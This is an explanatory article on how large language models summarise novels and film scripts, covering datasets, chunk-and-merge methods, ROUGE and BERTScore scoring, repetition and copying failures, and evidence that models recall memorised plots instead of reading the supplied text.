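# How large language models fail at summarising books and film scripts: repetition, copying and possible memorisation

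## Summarising a whole book or film script with a language model

Automatic summarisation uses a computer to produce a short text that keeps the main content of a longer one. For most of the field's history, the longer text was a news article or a scientific paper. Novels and film scripts are harder to summarise because they run to tens or hundreds of thousands of words, an early event may explain one near the end, and readers must infer much of the story from dialogue. Since about 2023, researchers have used large language models to summarise them. These are programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next and can follow instructions in plain English.

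Some summaries of whole books and film scripts repeat one sentence again and again, or copy stretches of the text instead of summarising it. Others are good, but these are often of famous works, whose plots the model could have learned in training from the many accounts online. The summary alone rarely shows whether the model drew on the text it was given or recalled the plot from training. The evidence depends on how researchers supply the text, which works they choose and how they score the output.

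### Tokens, context windows and prompts

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. The window usually has to hold the instruction, the book and the summary as the model writes it.

Long context windows need a lot of memory. Nearly all current models use the transformer design, in which a step called self-attention relates every token to every other. Saxena, Tang and Keller (2025) explain in *End-to-End Long Document Summarization using Gradient Caching* that, in the simplest implementation, the memory this step needs grows with the square of the text's length. Doubling the text therefore quadruples the memory, and a book of 139,000 tokens needs about fifteen times as much as a script of 36,000. Developers of summarisation systems long dealt with this by truncating the text, keeping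 only the first 16,000 tokens or so. Truncation is tolerable for news, where the main facts come first, but it discards almost nine tenths of a 139,000-token novel.

Context windows have grown a great deal. BART, a widely used summarisation model from 2019, takes 1,024 tokens. In *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), Meta's LLaMA 2 had a window of 4,096 tokens and OpenAI's GPT-4 about 8,000, while Anthropic's Claude 2 could take pieces of 88,000. Saxena and colleagues used a window of 128,000 tokens when they tested GPT-4o and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, announced in February 2024, has a window of a million.

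A context window of 128,000 tokens can hold three film scripts of average length, so an experiment with that window can give the model most scripts in full. The average book in the main test collection has 139,219 tokens, slightly too many to fit, and the longest has 642,376. A window of a million tokens can hold any book in the collection.

Zero-shot summarisation means asking a model for a summary with no examples and no training on the task. The alternative is fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on pairs of texts and summaries. Saxena and colleagues used a simple zero-shot prompt that asked for a summary "in detail like a plot summary and include all the main events", followed by the text of the book or script. This is called a full-text prompt. They also tried a title-only prompt, which gave the title and year but none of the text.

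### Working in pieces

When context windows were small, the way to summarise a whole book was chunk-and-merge, which means summarising the text piece by piece and then combining the partial summaries. Chang and colleagues compared two versions of this method. Both start by splitting the book into non-overlapping chunks that end at the end of a sentence. Their books averaged 190,000 tokens, or about 93 chunks of 2,048 tokens each.

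In hierarchical merging, the model first summarises each chunk separately. It then merges neighbouring summaries, taking as many at a time as fit in its context window with room left for the answer, and repeats this until one summary remains. If four summaries fit into a prompt, 64 of them become 16, then four, then one, after 85 calls to the model in total. The merging prompts can also include summaries of earlier text for context. Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow this procedure in 2021, and Chang and colleagues later used it without the training. The procedure is weakest in the first round, when the model summarises late chapters with no knowledge of the earlier ones. This most affects stories with flashbacks or several narrators.

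In incremental updating, the model summarises the first chunk of the book, then receives that summary with the second chunk and revises it to include the new events, and so on to the end. Chang and colleagues found that models were much more likely to add to a running summary than to cut from it. They used a separate prompt to make the model shorten the summary whenever it exceeded a set limit (900 or 1,200 tokens, depending on the experiment).

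Annotators compared 100 pairs of GPT-4 summaries, each pair containing one incremental and one merged summary. They found the incremental summary more detailed in 83 pairs, but they preferred the structure of the merged summary in 59 pairs and that of the incremental summary in 35. Neither method prevents a model from using what it learned in training, because a single chunk that mentions Elizabeth Bennet and Mr Darcy may be enough for the model to identify the novel.

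### ScriptBase, MovieSum and BookSum

Three collections of texts, each paired with human-written reference summaries, recur in this research.

The oldest dataset is ScriptBase, which Gorinski and Lapata (2015) introduced in *Movie Script Summarization as Graph-based Scene Extraction*. They collected 1,276 scripts by automatically crawling websites such as imsdb.com and matched them with material from Wikipedia and the film database IMDb. Their program was meant for the readers whom studios hire to sift incoming screenplays, and it selected scenes rather than writing prose. The data split now in use comes from Saxena and Keller (2024), in *Select and Summarize*, and has 824 scripts for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. Of the 100 validation and test films, 80 come from ScriptBase and 20 are recent releases. A "ScriptBase" score on this split is therefore based on 50 films, a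 few of which may be newer than the original collection.

Saxena and Keller (2024) also built a larger collection, MovieSum, starting from 5,639 script files on screenplay websites. They removed duplicates, incomplete scripts, files with scanning errors and films without a plot section on Wikipedia, which left 2,200 scripts. They formatted these by hand to separate scene headings, speakers, dialogue and description. MovieSum includes the 917 scripts in the formatted part of ScriptBase, so agreement between results on the two collections is weaker confirmation than it looks. In both collections, the Wikipedia plot describes the released film, but the script may be a draft that differs from it.

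The standard collection for books is *BookSum* (Kryściński, Rajani and colleagues, 2021). Its novels, plays and stories come from Project Gutenberg, an online library of works out of copyright, and its summaries come from online study guides, through copies in the Web Archive. It covers 217 titles but has 405 pairs of book and summary, because several guides often cover the same work. *BookSum* also has chapter and paragraph versions, which are much larger. The team removed the title, author and publisher from each file, so a prompt containing the full text does not directly identify the book, although the characters' names may reveal it.

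| Collection | Texts | Mean length of text | Source of reference summaries | Mean length of summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScriptBase | 1,276 scripts, films of 1909–2013 | 35,956 tokens (about 29,000 words) | Wikipedia and IMDb | 738 words |
| MovieSum | 2,200 scripts, films of 1930–2023 | about 29,000 words | Wikipedia plot sections | 717 words |
| BookSum, whole books | 217 titles, 405 pairs | 139,219 tokens (about 112,900 words) | Online study guides | 1,167 words |

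The word and token counts are consistent with each other: in scripts and books alike, five tokens come to about four words.

BookSum includes only books that already had a study guide, and MovieSum only films whose plots were described on Wikipedia, so the collections favour works that people have already summarised in public. Chang and colleagues say that both BookSum's books and its summaries are in the training data of existing models. Researchers still use these collections. *NexusSum* (2025), a system in which several language-model agents summarise in stages, was tested on BookSum, MovieSum and a set derived partly from ScriptBase.

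Kryściński and colleagues divided each text into quarters and counted where the words of the reference summary occur. In BookSum, they are spread fairly evenly over all four quarters, whereas in news articles they cluster in the first. A model that works only from the opening chapters of a book should therefore miss a good part of what the reference contains, so BookSum is in this respect suited to testing whether a model has read the whole text.

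### How researchers score a summary

People have to know a book to judge a summary of it, so careful human evaluation is slow and expensive. For this reason, Kryściński and colleagues had annotators rate the factual accuracy of paragraph summaries but gave up on rating summaries of chapters and whole books. Most papers rely on automatic scores that compare the model's summary with a reference summary.

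The commonest are the ROUGE scores, which Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. In Lin's original form both measure recall:

ROUGE-N = (sequences of N words in the reference that also occur in the summary) ÷ (all sequences of N words in the reference)

Papers now usually report F1, which combines recall (R) with precision (P), the share of the summary's sequences that occur in the reference. The formula is 2PR ÷ (P + R), and authors commonly multiply the result by 100.

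ROUGE-L measures the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman", and two systems produce "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". All three sentences have four words, so recall, precision and F1 are equal. Both outputs share three of the reference's four words, so each gets a ROUGE-1 score of 3/4. Both share only one of its three word pairs, "the gunman", so each gets a ROUGE-2 score of 1/3. These two measures therefore score a sentence that reverses who killed whom as highly as one that only gets the tense wrong. ROUGE-L gives the first output 3/4, because it has "police … the gunman" in the right order, and the second 2/4, because its longest match is "the gunman".

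ROUGE-L has two variants, which give very different scores on long summaries. The first finds the longest common subsequence over the whole text. The second takes each reference sentence, collects the words matched in order by any sentence of the summary, and adds up the results. Suppose the reference reads "The king dies. The prince flees." and the summary has the same two sentences in reverse order. The longest common subsequence over the whole text has three of the six words, so the first variant gives a score of 0.5. The second variant matches every word and gives a score of 1.

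The names of the two ROUGE-L variants are confusing. Google's *rouge-score 0.1.2* (2022), a widely used software package, labels the whole-text variant "sentence-level" and the one that goes sentence by sentence "summary-level". Papers often print just "ROUGE-L". In the comparison by Saxena and colleagues, ROUGE-L is just below ROUGE-1 for the two zero-shot language models but less than half of ROUGE-1 for the system they trained themselves. For summaries of several hundred words, this difference probably means that the ROUGE-L column mixes the two variants. Comparing ROUGE-L among the language models is still sound, but comparing them with the trained system is doubtful.

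ROUGE also rewards length. Saxena and Keller scored the opening of the script as if it were a summary. The first 512 tokens scored 10.35 on ROUGE-1, and the first 1,024 scored 17.93. A model can therefore get a low but nonzero score just by copying its input, so a score in this range is not evidence of summarising. Copying does poorly on ROUGE-2 because human summarisers use their own wording. In MovieSum, 93% of the three-word sequences in the reference summaries do not appear in the script.

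BERTScore matches each token of one summary with the most similar token of the other. It measures similarity by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that a pretrained language model uses to represent tokens in context, and averages the results into precision, recall and F1. A paraphrase can therefore get credit that it would not get under ROUGE. Kryściński and colleagues doubted that BERTScore suits long, freely worded summaries, because its values fell as the references grew longer. The model that produces the embeddings also has an input limit. Papers also report BERTScore on different scales. The values from Kryściński and colleagues never rise above about 0.2, while those from Saxena and colleagues run from about 40 to 65.

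### Three kinds of memorised material

"Memorisation" can mean that a model has learned the words of the book, the words of a published summary, or the book's plot. It may have learned any one of these in training without the other two.

A model that has memorised the text of a book during training can reproduce passages verbatim even when the prompt doesn't contain them. This helps little with a summary, since a recited chapter is a poor account of a novel. It also makes the source of copied text harder to identify. If a model is given the full text of a Jane Austen novel and outputs a page of it, the page may come from the prompt or from training, and the output looks the same in both cases.

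A published summary that the model has memorised is a greater threat to the scores, because it may be the reference itself. Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the first few words of reference summaries from BookSum, and for several the model supplied the rest. Such output would earn a high ROUGE score even though the model hadn't summarised anything.

Plot knowledge is less tied to particular wording than a memorised summary, because a model can acquire it from reviews, essays, encyclopaedia articles and forum discussions and express it in wording that matches none of them. A model can learn a film's plot from Wikipedia without training on the script. Kryściński and colleagues compared study guides to the same book and found much the same content in very different words. A model that retells a plot in its own words should therefore overlap with the reference about as much as one study guide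 overlaps with another. A ROUGE-2 score far above that level would suggest that the model had memorised a summary.

If a prompt gives only the title of a book or film, the model has no text in the prompt to copy. A good answer could still come from a particular published summary or from general knowledge of the story, and this test alone cannot distinguish between them.

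## What goes wrong: repetition, copied passages and incoherence

Saxena and colleagues gave two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, the full text of scripts and books and asked for plot summaries. They report that the models "frequently produce incoherent or repetitive passages drawn verbatim from the source". This describes three faults, which can also occur separately. Input copying means reproducing passages from the prompt word for word. A repetition loop is the model repeating the same phrase, sentence or passage again and again. Incoherence is harder to define, because the sentences may be new and grammatical, but a reader cannot follow who did what, or why.

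Saxena and colleagues did not count how often each fault occurred or distinguish GPT-4o's faults from Llama's, and they printed none of the faulty summaries. They add that the models occasionally seemed to have memorised the test works, since both scored higher when the prompt gave only a title and year. They did measure how closely the summaries match human ones, and those scores are the best available guide to how bad the output was.

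### The comparison with CachED BART

The paper mainly presents CachED BART, a small summarisation model that can learn from whole books. BART has an encoder, which turns text into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which uses them to write the summary. In CachED BART, the encoder reads the book in chunks of 1,024 tokens, and the decoder draws on all the chunks at once. Training such a model on a book would normally fill the computer's memory with intermediate results. Saxena and colleagues discard these after each chunk and recompute them when needed to adjust the model.

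The larger version of CachED BART has 406 million parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training), about a twentieth as many as Llama 3.1 8B. Saxena and colleagues trained it separately on ScriptBase and on BookSum. They also fine-tuned Llama on examples of at most 10,240 tokens, less than a third of the length of an average script and about a fourteenth of the length of an average book.

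| Collection | Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | ROUGE-L ÷ ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScriptBase | Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 14.63 | 2.17 | 13.68 | 43.97 | 0.94 |
| ScriptBase | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 23.34 | 4.8 | 18.63 | 46.98 | 0.80 |
| ScriptBase | GPT-4o, zero-shot | 42.02 | 10.2 | 38.94 | 56.24 | 0.93 |
| ScriptBase | CachED BART | 50.2 | 14.9 | 20.4 | 64.6 | 0.41 |
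| BookSum | Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 12.61 | 2.12 | 11.81 | 41.28 | 0.94 |
| BookSum | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 29.19 | 4.17 | 28.06 | 50.12 | 0.96 |
| BookSum | GPT-4o, zero-shot | 29.97 | 6.44 | 27.92 | 51.62 | 0.93 |
| BookSum | CachED BART | 42.8 | 10.5 | 18.8 | 54.4 | 0.44 |

On ROUGE-1, CachED BART scored more than three times as high as zero-shot Llama on both collections. GPT-4o came much closer to CachED BART, especially on scripts. Fine-tuning more than doubled Llama's ROUGE-1 on books and brought it almost level with GPT-4o. Some of the advantage of training on reference summaries comes from learning their usual length and phrasing, both of which raise ROUGE scores, rather than from understanding the story.

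A high score also doesn't guarantee a readable summary. Saxena and colleagues print a badly muddled summary of *Sense and Sensibility* by CachED BART. Mrs Jennings becomes Marianne's mother, John Dashwood is engaged to Lucy, and the family's name appears as "Dashwars", "Dashwalts" and "Dashwalds". A summary of the same novel by SLED, an earlier system that also reads in chunks, repeatedly mentions the family's plans to move house. The incoherent summaries that readers can inspect come from small trained models, one of which has the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores in the table. Saxena and colleagues asked people to rate coherence, but only for 20 summaries of meetings, none of them by GPT-4o or Llama.

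### Two kinds of ROUGE-L in one table

On ROUGE-L, however, GPT-4o appears to beat CachED BART by a wide margin on both collections, but the ROUGE-L column probably mixes the whole-text and sentence-by-sentence variants of the metric.

The ratios in the last column suggest this. Under the whole-text variant, dividing ROUGE-L by ROUGE-1 gives roughly the share of matching words that appear in the same order in both summaries. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.93 would then mean that about 93% of the matching words kept the same order throughout a 700-word summary. Two people retelling a plot in their own words could hardly match that closely, and an average that high across 50 films is even less plausible. Under the sentence-by-sentence variant, ratios above 0.9 are not unusual. CachED BART's ratios of 0.41 and 0.44 look like they come from whole-text scores.

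Results for LED, a summarisation model that takes about 16,000 tokens, also support this reading. LED appears in both this paper and the MovieSum paper by Saxena and Keller. After training on film scripts, it had nearly the same ROUGE-1 score on ScriptBase (45.5) and MovieSum (44.85), but its ROUGE-L score was 19.4 on ScriptBase and 43.12 on MovieSum. With similar films and ROUGE-1 scores, the ROUGE-L scores should not differ this much unless the two papers calculated them differently.

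This is an inference, because Saxena and colleagues name the software they used (the original Perl version of ROUGE) but not the variant. CachED BART does better than both language models on the other three measures.

### How close Llama came to plain copying

Llama's zero-shot scores on film scripts are about what a program would get by copying out the first few pages. On ScriptBase, Llama scored 14.63 on ROUGE-1, 2.17 on ROUGE-2 and 13.68 on ROUGE-L. Saxena and Keller tested copying on MovieSum by using the first 768 tokens of each script as its summary, which scored 14.43, 1.79 and 13.76. The ROUGE-L figures seem to be comparable, since the copying baseline's ROUGE-L score is 0.95 times its ROUGE-1 score.

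The comparison gets worse for Llama once length is taken into account. Its median output on ScriptBase was 1,026.5 tokens, and the first 1,024 tokens of a MovieSum script scored 17.93 on ROUGE-1, about three points more than Llama. Repeated sentences could explain Llama's lower score. ROUGE credits a word only as many times as it occurs in the reference, so repeating a sentence lengthens the output without adding many matches.

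The summary lengths are also consistent with repetitive output. Llama's median on BookSum was 1,017 tokens. Its medians on both collections were close to 1,024, which suggests that a cap on output length cut off many of the summaries. A model caught in a loop often keeps generating text until it reaches such a cap, though a sound but long-winded summary would reach it too. GPT-4o's medians were 704 tokens for scripts and 719.5 for books, with no sign of a cap.

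The match with the copying baseline is only limited evidence of copying. The ScriptBase scores come from 50 films, on which Saxena and colleagues did not run the baseline. The baseline score comes from a different test set, although the two collections overlap and have scripts and summaries of similar length. A low score also does not show that a model copied, because one that wandered off the subject or commented on the script instead of telling its story could score just as badly.

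Copying alone does not push ROUGE down this far either. Saxena and Keller also tried TextRank, an older method that ranks sentences by their links to the rest of the text and copies out the top ones unchanged. It scored 33.32 on ROUGE-1 and 5.27 on ROUGE-2, more than twice Llama's scores. It also beat the two language models they tested zero-shot on MovieSum, FLAN-UL2 (23.62 on ROUGE-1) and Vicuna 13B (16.35). Copying well-chosen sentences from all over a script can therefore produce a passable score. Llama's scores are more like those of a model that copied from one place, or copied the same passage several times.

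GPT-4o, by contrast, scored 42.02 on ROUGE-1 and 10.2 on ROUGE-2 for scripts, far above any of the copying baselines. It could hardly have scored so high if much of its output had been long copied passages or loops, so the remark about frequent repetition probably applies much more to Llama than to GPT-4o.

### Counting copied and repeated words

Researchers can count repetition and copying without a reference summary. For copying, they take every sequence of, say, four words in the summary and check whether it also occurs in the source. They usually report the percentage of sequences that do not, which are called "novel".

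Suppose a script contains the sentence "The captain opened the sealed letter and read it aloud to the crew before dawn." One model outputs "The captain opened the sealed letter and read it aloud." These ten words contain seven four-word sequences, all of which are in the script. Another model writes "The captain tells the crew about the letter before dawn." Eight of its ten words and three of its nine word pairs are in the script, but none of its seven four-word sequences is. Shared four-word sequences are better evidence of copying than shared single words, because any summary has to reuse the names and objects of the story.

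Human summaries show the same pattern. In MovieSum's reference summaries, 31.69% of single words, 68.88% of word pairs and 98.6% of four-word sequences do not appear in the script. An average reference has 717 words, so about ten of its 714 four-word sequences appear in the script. A single copied sentence of 13 words would account for all ten. If a model copied a 100-word paragraph into a summary of this length, about 14% of the summary's four-word sequences would appear in the script, ten times the human average. Passages like those Saxena and colleagues describe would be easy to detect this way.

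*SCURank* (2026) defines two related measures. Coverage is the proportion of a summary's words that appear in the source, and density is the average length of the unbroken stretches that the summary shares with the source. In the example, the copied sentence has a coverage of 100% and forms one stretch of ten words. The paraphrase still has a coverage of 80%, but no stretch longer than two words, so density is the better guide to verbatim copying. On news articles, *SCURank* found that small models trained on the summaries of larger ones still copied more than either the larger models or people did.

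Researchers measure repetition by counting word sequences that recur within a summary. The output "He opens the door. He opens the door. He opens the door." has ten three-word sequences but only four different ones, so six of the ten, or 60%, repeat an earlier one. If the first occurrence of a recurring sequence also counted as repeated, the figure would be 100%. Because the counting method can change the result this much, it is safest to compare these percentages only within one paper.

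The measures of repetition and copying are independent. A model could keep repeating a sentence it made up without copying anything from the source, or copy a whole chapter without repeating itself. Testing the claim by Saxena and colleagues would require applying both measures to the summaries by Llama and GPT-4o.

### Incoherence in summaries of new books

Chang and colleagues asked people to look for incoherence, which word counts cannot detect. Their study, *BooookScore* (2023 and 2024), covers models that are now several generations old, but it remains the most detailed account of how a language model's book summaries go wrong. They bought 100 books published within the previous year, for which they could find no summaries online. GPT-4 summarised each book in two ways, by hierarchical merging and by incremental updating, using chunks of 4,096 tokens.

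Four experienced proofreaders each read the summaries of 25 books without having the books themselves. They marked every passage that confused them and wrote a question about it, such as "Who is this mysterious man?" They made 1,193 annotations, 840 on the updated summaries and 353 on the merged ones. Chang and colleagues showed such annotations to another of the proofreaders, who agreed in 79.7% of cases that the passage was confusing. The team then sorted the annotations into eight types.

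| Error type | What is wrong in the summary | Errors per 100 sentences, incremental updating | Errors per 100 sentences, hierarchical merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A person, object or place appears without enough explanation | 7.3 | 3.71 |
| Event omission | An event appears with key details missing | 4.25 | 2.27 |
| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing or unclear | 2.75 | 1.21 |
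| Discontinuity | The story jumps suddenly in time or point of view | 2.23 | 1.56 |
| Duplication | The same information appears twice | 2.12 | 1.18 |
| Salience | A detail has no bearing on the main plot | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| Inconsistency | Parts of the story contradict each other | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Language | Spelling, grammar or wording is faulty | 0.82 | 0.71 |

GPT-4's summaries were incoherent mostly because they left out information. The three kinds of omission made up about 65% of the errors in the updated summaries and 57% in the merged ones. Duplication accounted for roughly a tenth in each case, and it was mild. In one summary, for example, a character twice deals with the funding of a school roof, which is much less severe than a loop of repeated text. Inconsistencies were rare but could be glaring, as when a man apparently marries his brother to their own mother.

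Merging did better than updating on every type of error except inconsistency. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the more complicated instructions for updating, which require the model to decide at each step what to add, what to drop and whether to reorganise. They also gave GPT-4 science fiction stories of 4,000 to 6,000 words, short enough to summarise mostly in one go. Its ROUGE-L score was 14.9 in one go, 13.7 when it updated a summary every 512 tokens and 13.2 when it did so every 256. The drop is small, but it suggests that some of the incoherence comes from working in pieces and not from poor comprehension of the story.

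If a model invents a detail while summarising one chunk of a book, later merging steps receive the invention and not the original text. These proofreaders could not have detected such errors without the books. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that repeated merging can amplify them. They had Llama 3.1 summarise 194 books published after 2022 and found that adding passages from the book at each merge made the summaries more accurate. Some of the measured gains need careful interpretation, however, because measures that check a summary against its source, such as AlignScore, cannot penalise copied sentences, which agree with the source perfectly. The smaller Llama model gained about ten points on AlignScore when they replaced its partial summaries entirely with passages from the book.

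### LLaMA 2's repetition

Human annotation cost $15 per summary, so Chang and colleagues automated it. Their program gives GPT-4 a summary, one sentence from it and a list of the eight error types with examples, and asks whether the sentence contains any of them. The BooookScore is the percentage of sentences in which GPT-4 finds none:

BooookScore = 100 × (sentences with no error) ÷ (all sentences)

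The proofreaders accepted 78.2% of GPT-4's annotations, almost the same share as for human ones. Human annotations gave scores of 82.1 for the updated summaries and 89.4 for the merged ones, close to the 82.4 and 90.8 from GPT-4's annotations. Chang and colleagues then scored five models, this time with a lower limit on summary length, and also counted new and repeated three-word sequences.

| Model and chunk size | BooookScore, merging / updating | New three-word sequences, merging / updating | Repeated three-word sequences, merging / updating |
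|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2, 2,048 tokens | 91.1 / 78.6 | 88.4% / 89.4% | 1.3% / 1.9% |
| Claude 2, 88,000 tokens | 90.3 / 90.9 | 87.1% / 84.7% | 2.0% / 1.9% |
| GPT-4, 2,048 tokens | 89.1 / 82.5 | 82.4% / 84.1% | 4.2% / 3.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2,048 tokens | 84.2 / 67.0 | 82.8% / 68.2% | 9.0% / 3.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, 2,048 tokens | 81.5 / 64.5 | 85.9% / 82.3% | 4.1% / 3.5% |
| LLaMA 2 7B, 2,048 tokens | 72.4 / failed | 76.4% / failed | 36.1% / failed |

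More than a third of the three-word sequences in LLaMA 2's merged summaries were repeats, compared with 4.2% for GPT-4 and at most 2.0% for Claude 2. Mixtral's weights are also public, but its summaries were no more repetitive than GPT-4's, so not all open models had this problem.

When updating a summary, LLaMA 2 copied text from the chunks until it reached the length limit, then did not shorten the result when instructed to. This is the closest parallel to what Saxena and colleagues later saw in Llama 3.1. It happened even though Chang and colleagues used a version already trained to summarise long texts, including BookSum. The prompts were only a few thousand tokens long, so a model can copy its input even when that input is much shorter than a book.

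LLaMA 2's score of 72.4 is probably too high. GPT-4 was less likely than the proofreaders to mark duplication, which was LLaMA 2's main fault. Before scoring, Chang and colleagues also cut each LLaMA 2 summary off at the last punctuation mark and deleted sentences that the model had copied from the prompt.

Summaries can contain a lot of copied text but little repetition. In GPT-3.5 Turbo's updated summaries, nearly a third of the three-word sequences also occurred in the book, the highest share in the table, but only 3.5% were repeats. Some overlap with the source is normal, and a long book offers more chances for it than a film script. Comparing models that summarised the same books is therefore more informative than comparing them with MovieSum's human summaries, in which 93% of three-word sequences were new.

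### Newer models

Repetition was still a problem in late 2025. *Not too long do read* (2025), a study of very short summaries of scientific papers, found repetitive or wordy output to varying degrees in several models, including Qwen3 and Llama 4, whose summaries varied greatly in length. The models also copied phrases from five training examples. The study measured this copying with the same count of three-word sequences, but compared the summaries with the examples instead of the source.

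*Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on whole novels. Nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, summarised 150 novels of up to 488,101 tokens, and another model matched each sentence of a summary to the chapters it describes. When the prompt contained the novel, an average of 5% to 7% of sentences matched no chapter, compared with 9% in summaries from Wikipedia, whose writers often add background such as the year a story is set. Most of the models also followed the order of events about as closely as people did. Only Qwen 2.5 7B and GLM 4 9B, two of the smallest, were consistently worse at this.

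These results make frequent incoherence unlikely in the strongest models, but they do not rule out copying or repetition, because a copied or repeated sentence would still match its chapter. Llama 4 Scout's summaries averaged 1,257 tokens and varied more in length from book to book than any other model's, which may be a weak sign that it sometimes ran on. Gemini 3.1 Pro's summaries averaged 696 tokens and varied very little in length.

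Current models' summaries may still become somewhat less coherent as the source texts get longer. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human and model summaries of scientific papers, divided into three equal groups by length. For coherence, models scored 0.03 points higher than people on the shortest papers and 0.13 points lower on the longest. The human lead in accuracy also grew, from 0.26 to 0.57 points. Scientific papers are much shorter than novels and have no plot to follow, so the gaps may not be the same size for books.

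## The view that models recall the plot instead of reading the text

According to the recall view, good summaries in tests on books and films usually come from what the model learned about famous stories in training, and the long text in the prompt adds little or even gets in the way. For example, a model that can retell *Pride and Prejudice* without the novel in its prompt does not need to read the novel when given a copy. If this view is right, a high score on BookSum or ScriptBase measures knowledge of literature and film more than skill at summarising.

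### Summaries from a title and a year

The most direct evidence is an experiment in an appendix to the paper by Saxena and colleagues. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o to summarise each test work in ScriptBase and BookSum, once with the full text and once with only the title and year, and scored both sets of summaries against the human-written references.

| Collection | Model | ROUGE-1, full text / title and year | ROUGE-2, full text / title and year | ROUGE-L, full text / title and year | BERTScore, full text / title and year |
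|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScriptBase | Llama 3.1 8B | 14.63 / 25.36 | 2.17 / 4.06 | 13.68 / 24.35 | 43.97 / 44.93 |
| ScriptBase | GPT-4o | 42.02 / 45.03 | 10.2 / 11.68 | 38.94 / 41.85 | 56.24 / 57.36 |
| BookSum | Llama 3.1 8B | 12.61 / 32.67 | 2.12 / 4.83 | 11.81 / 31.71 | 41.28 / 56.00 |
| BookSum | GPT-4o | 29.97 / 38.65 | 6.44 / 9.69 | 27.92 / 36.31 | 51.62 / 55.75 |

Both models scored higher without the text, on every measure and on both collections. The biggest change was in Llama's book summaries, where ROUGE-1 rose from 12.61 to 32.67. Given only a title and a year, this small model scored higher than GPT-4o did with the whole book in its prompt, on every measure except ROUGE-2.

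Llama's full-text summaries were so poor that almost any fluent plot summary might have improved on them. GPT-4o is the more interesting case because its full-text summaries were already reasonable, yet its ROUGE-1 still rose by 3 points on scripts and almost 9 on books. Its BERTScore, which accounts for paraphrase, also rose, by 1.1 points on scripts and 4.1 on books, so the improvement probably didn't come only from matching more of the reference's exact words.

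Saxena and colleagues conclude that Llama and GPT-4o probably drew on "memorized content from pretraining" instead of working through the long text effectively. They add that the lower scores with the full document may reflect a weakness in handling very long texts. Recall alone would explain why a model does well without the book, but not why it does worse with it. Elsewhere they write more cautiously of "possible memorization" and of models that "occasionally" show it. The scores are also uncertain evidence of memorization, because a summary can gain ROUGE points through its length or style.

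If the models drew on memory, they mostly recalled plots rather than reciting the reference summaries. A summary identical to its reference gets a ROUGE-2 score of 100, so if GPT-4o had recited one BookSum reference in ten word for word, its average would have been at least 10. Its actual average was 9.69. GPT-4o could still have borrowed shorter passages.

GPT-4o also seems to have retained more about films than Llama. When prompted with only the title, GPT-4o led Llama by 6 points of ROUGE-1 on books but by almost 20 on scripts. BookSum consists of classics, so any model has had plenty of text about them to learn from. ScriptBase has a wider mix of films, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama may have retained much less about them.

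### Books and reference summaries in the training data

OpenAI does not disclose what it trained GPT-4 or GPT-4o on, so researchers have to infer it. The training data may well include text from both collections. BookSum's novels and its study guides, from sites such as CliffsNotes and GradeSaver, are all online. ScriptBase's reference summaries come from Wikipedia, which developers were using as training text well before the current models.

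*BooookScore* provides stronger evidence. Chang and colleagues got GPT-4 to complete several BookSum reference summaries, and a model trained only on the novel could not predict how a particular study guide continues. But the check was informal, and the paper doesn't report how many summaries they tried or how closely the completions matched. They also tested GPT-4, not the GPT-4o used in the title-only experiment. The result shows that some reference summaries were in the training data, but not what proportion.

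### Guessing a missing name

*Speak, Memory* (Chang, Cramer and colleagues, 2023) tested more systematically which novels OpenAI's models could recall. Its lead author is Kent Chang, not the Yapei Chang of *BooookScore*. The researchers took 100 short passages from each of 571 works of English-language fiction published between 1749 and 2020. Each passage had 40 to 60 tokens and contained one character's name and no other names of people or places. They replaced the name with a blank and asked the model to fill it in. The prompt told the model that it had seen the passage in training and had to guess even if it was unsure.

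In one passage from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, a man and his family go to the farm after two or three heavy rains, carrying baskets of seed yams, hoes and machetes, and begin planting. GPT-4 correctly supplied the missing name, "Okonkwo". The passage describes the man's work but gives no clue to his name, so the model must have drawn on some knowledge of the book.

The test is nearly impossible without such knowledge. One of the researchers tried it using only the passages and got none right. Always answering "Mary", the most frequent name, would have been correct 0.6% of the time. GPT-4 scored 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% on the first *Harry Potter* book, 70% on *Emma* and 62% on *Pride and Prejudice*. ChatGPT, running the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 82% on *Alice* but 13% on *Pride and Prejudice*.

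Scores on most novels were far below these figures. GPT-4 averaged 24.4% on novels published before 1923 and 23.5% on science fiction and fantasy, but 3.3% on bestsellers and 2.6% on books nominated for the Pulitzer Prize. On novels by Black authors, drawn from a research collection and a list of award winners, it averaged 1.7%. BookSum consists of the kind of older book on which GPT-4 scored highest. Chang and colleagues point out that many books in its held-out part, including *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* and *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, are among those the models had memorised most.

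To see whether a book's presence on the web explained the results, Chang, Cramer and colleagues searched Google for exact matches of a ten-word sequence from each of ten passages per book. They compared the number of results with GPT-4's accuracy using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the books in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later ones. They suspect that popularity increases both the number of results and GPT-4's accuracy, because widely read books are copied, quoted and discussed more. For books in copyright, the matches often came from study and review sites, including LitCharts, whose guides often combine quotations with a summary of each chapter. A model that learned a novel's sentences from such pages could also have learned its plot there.

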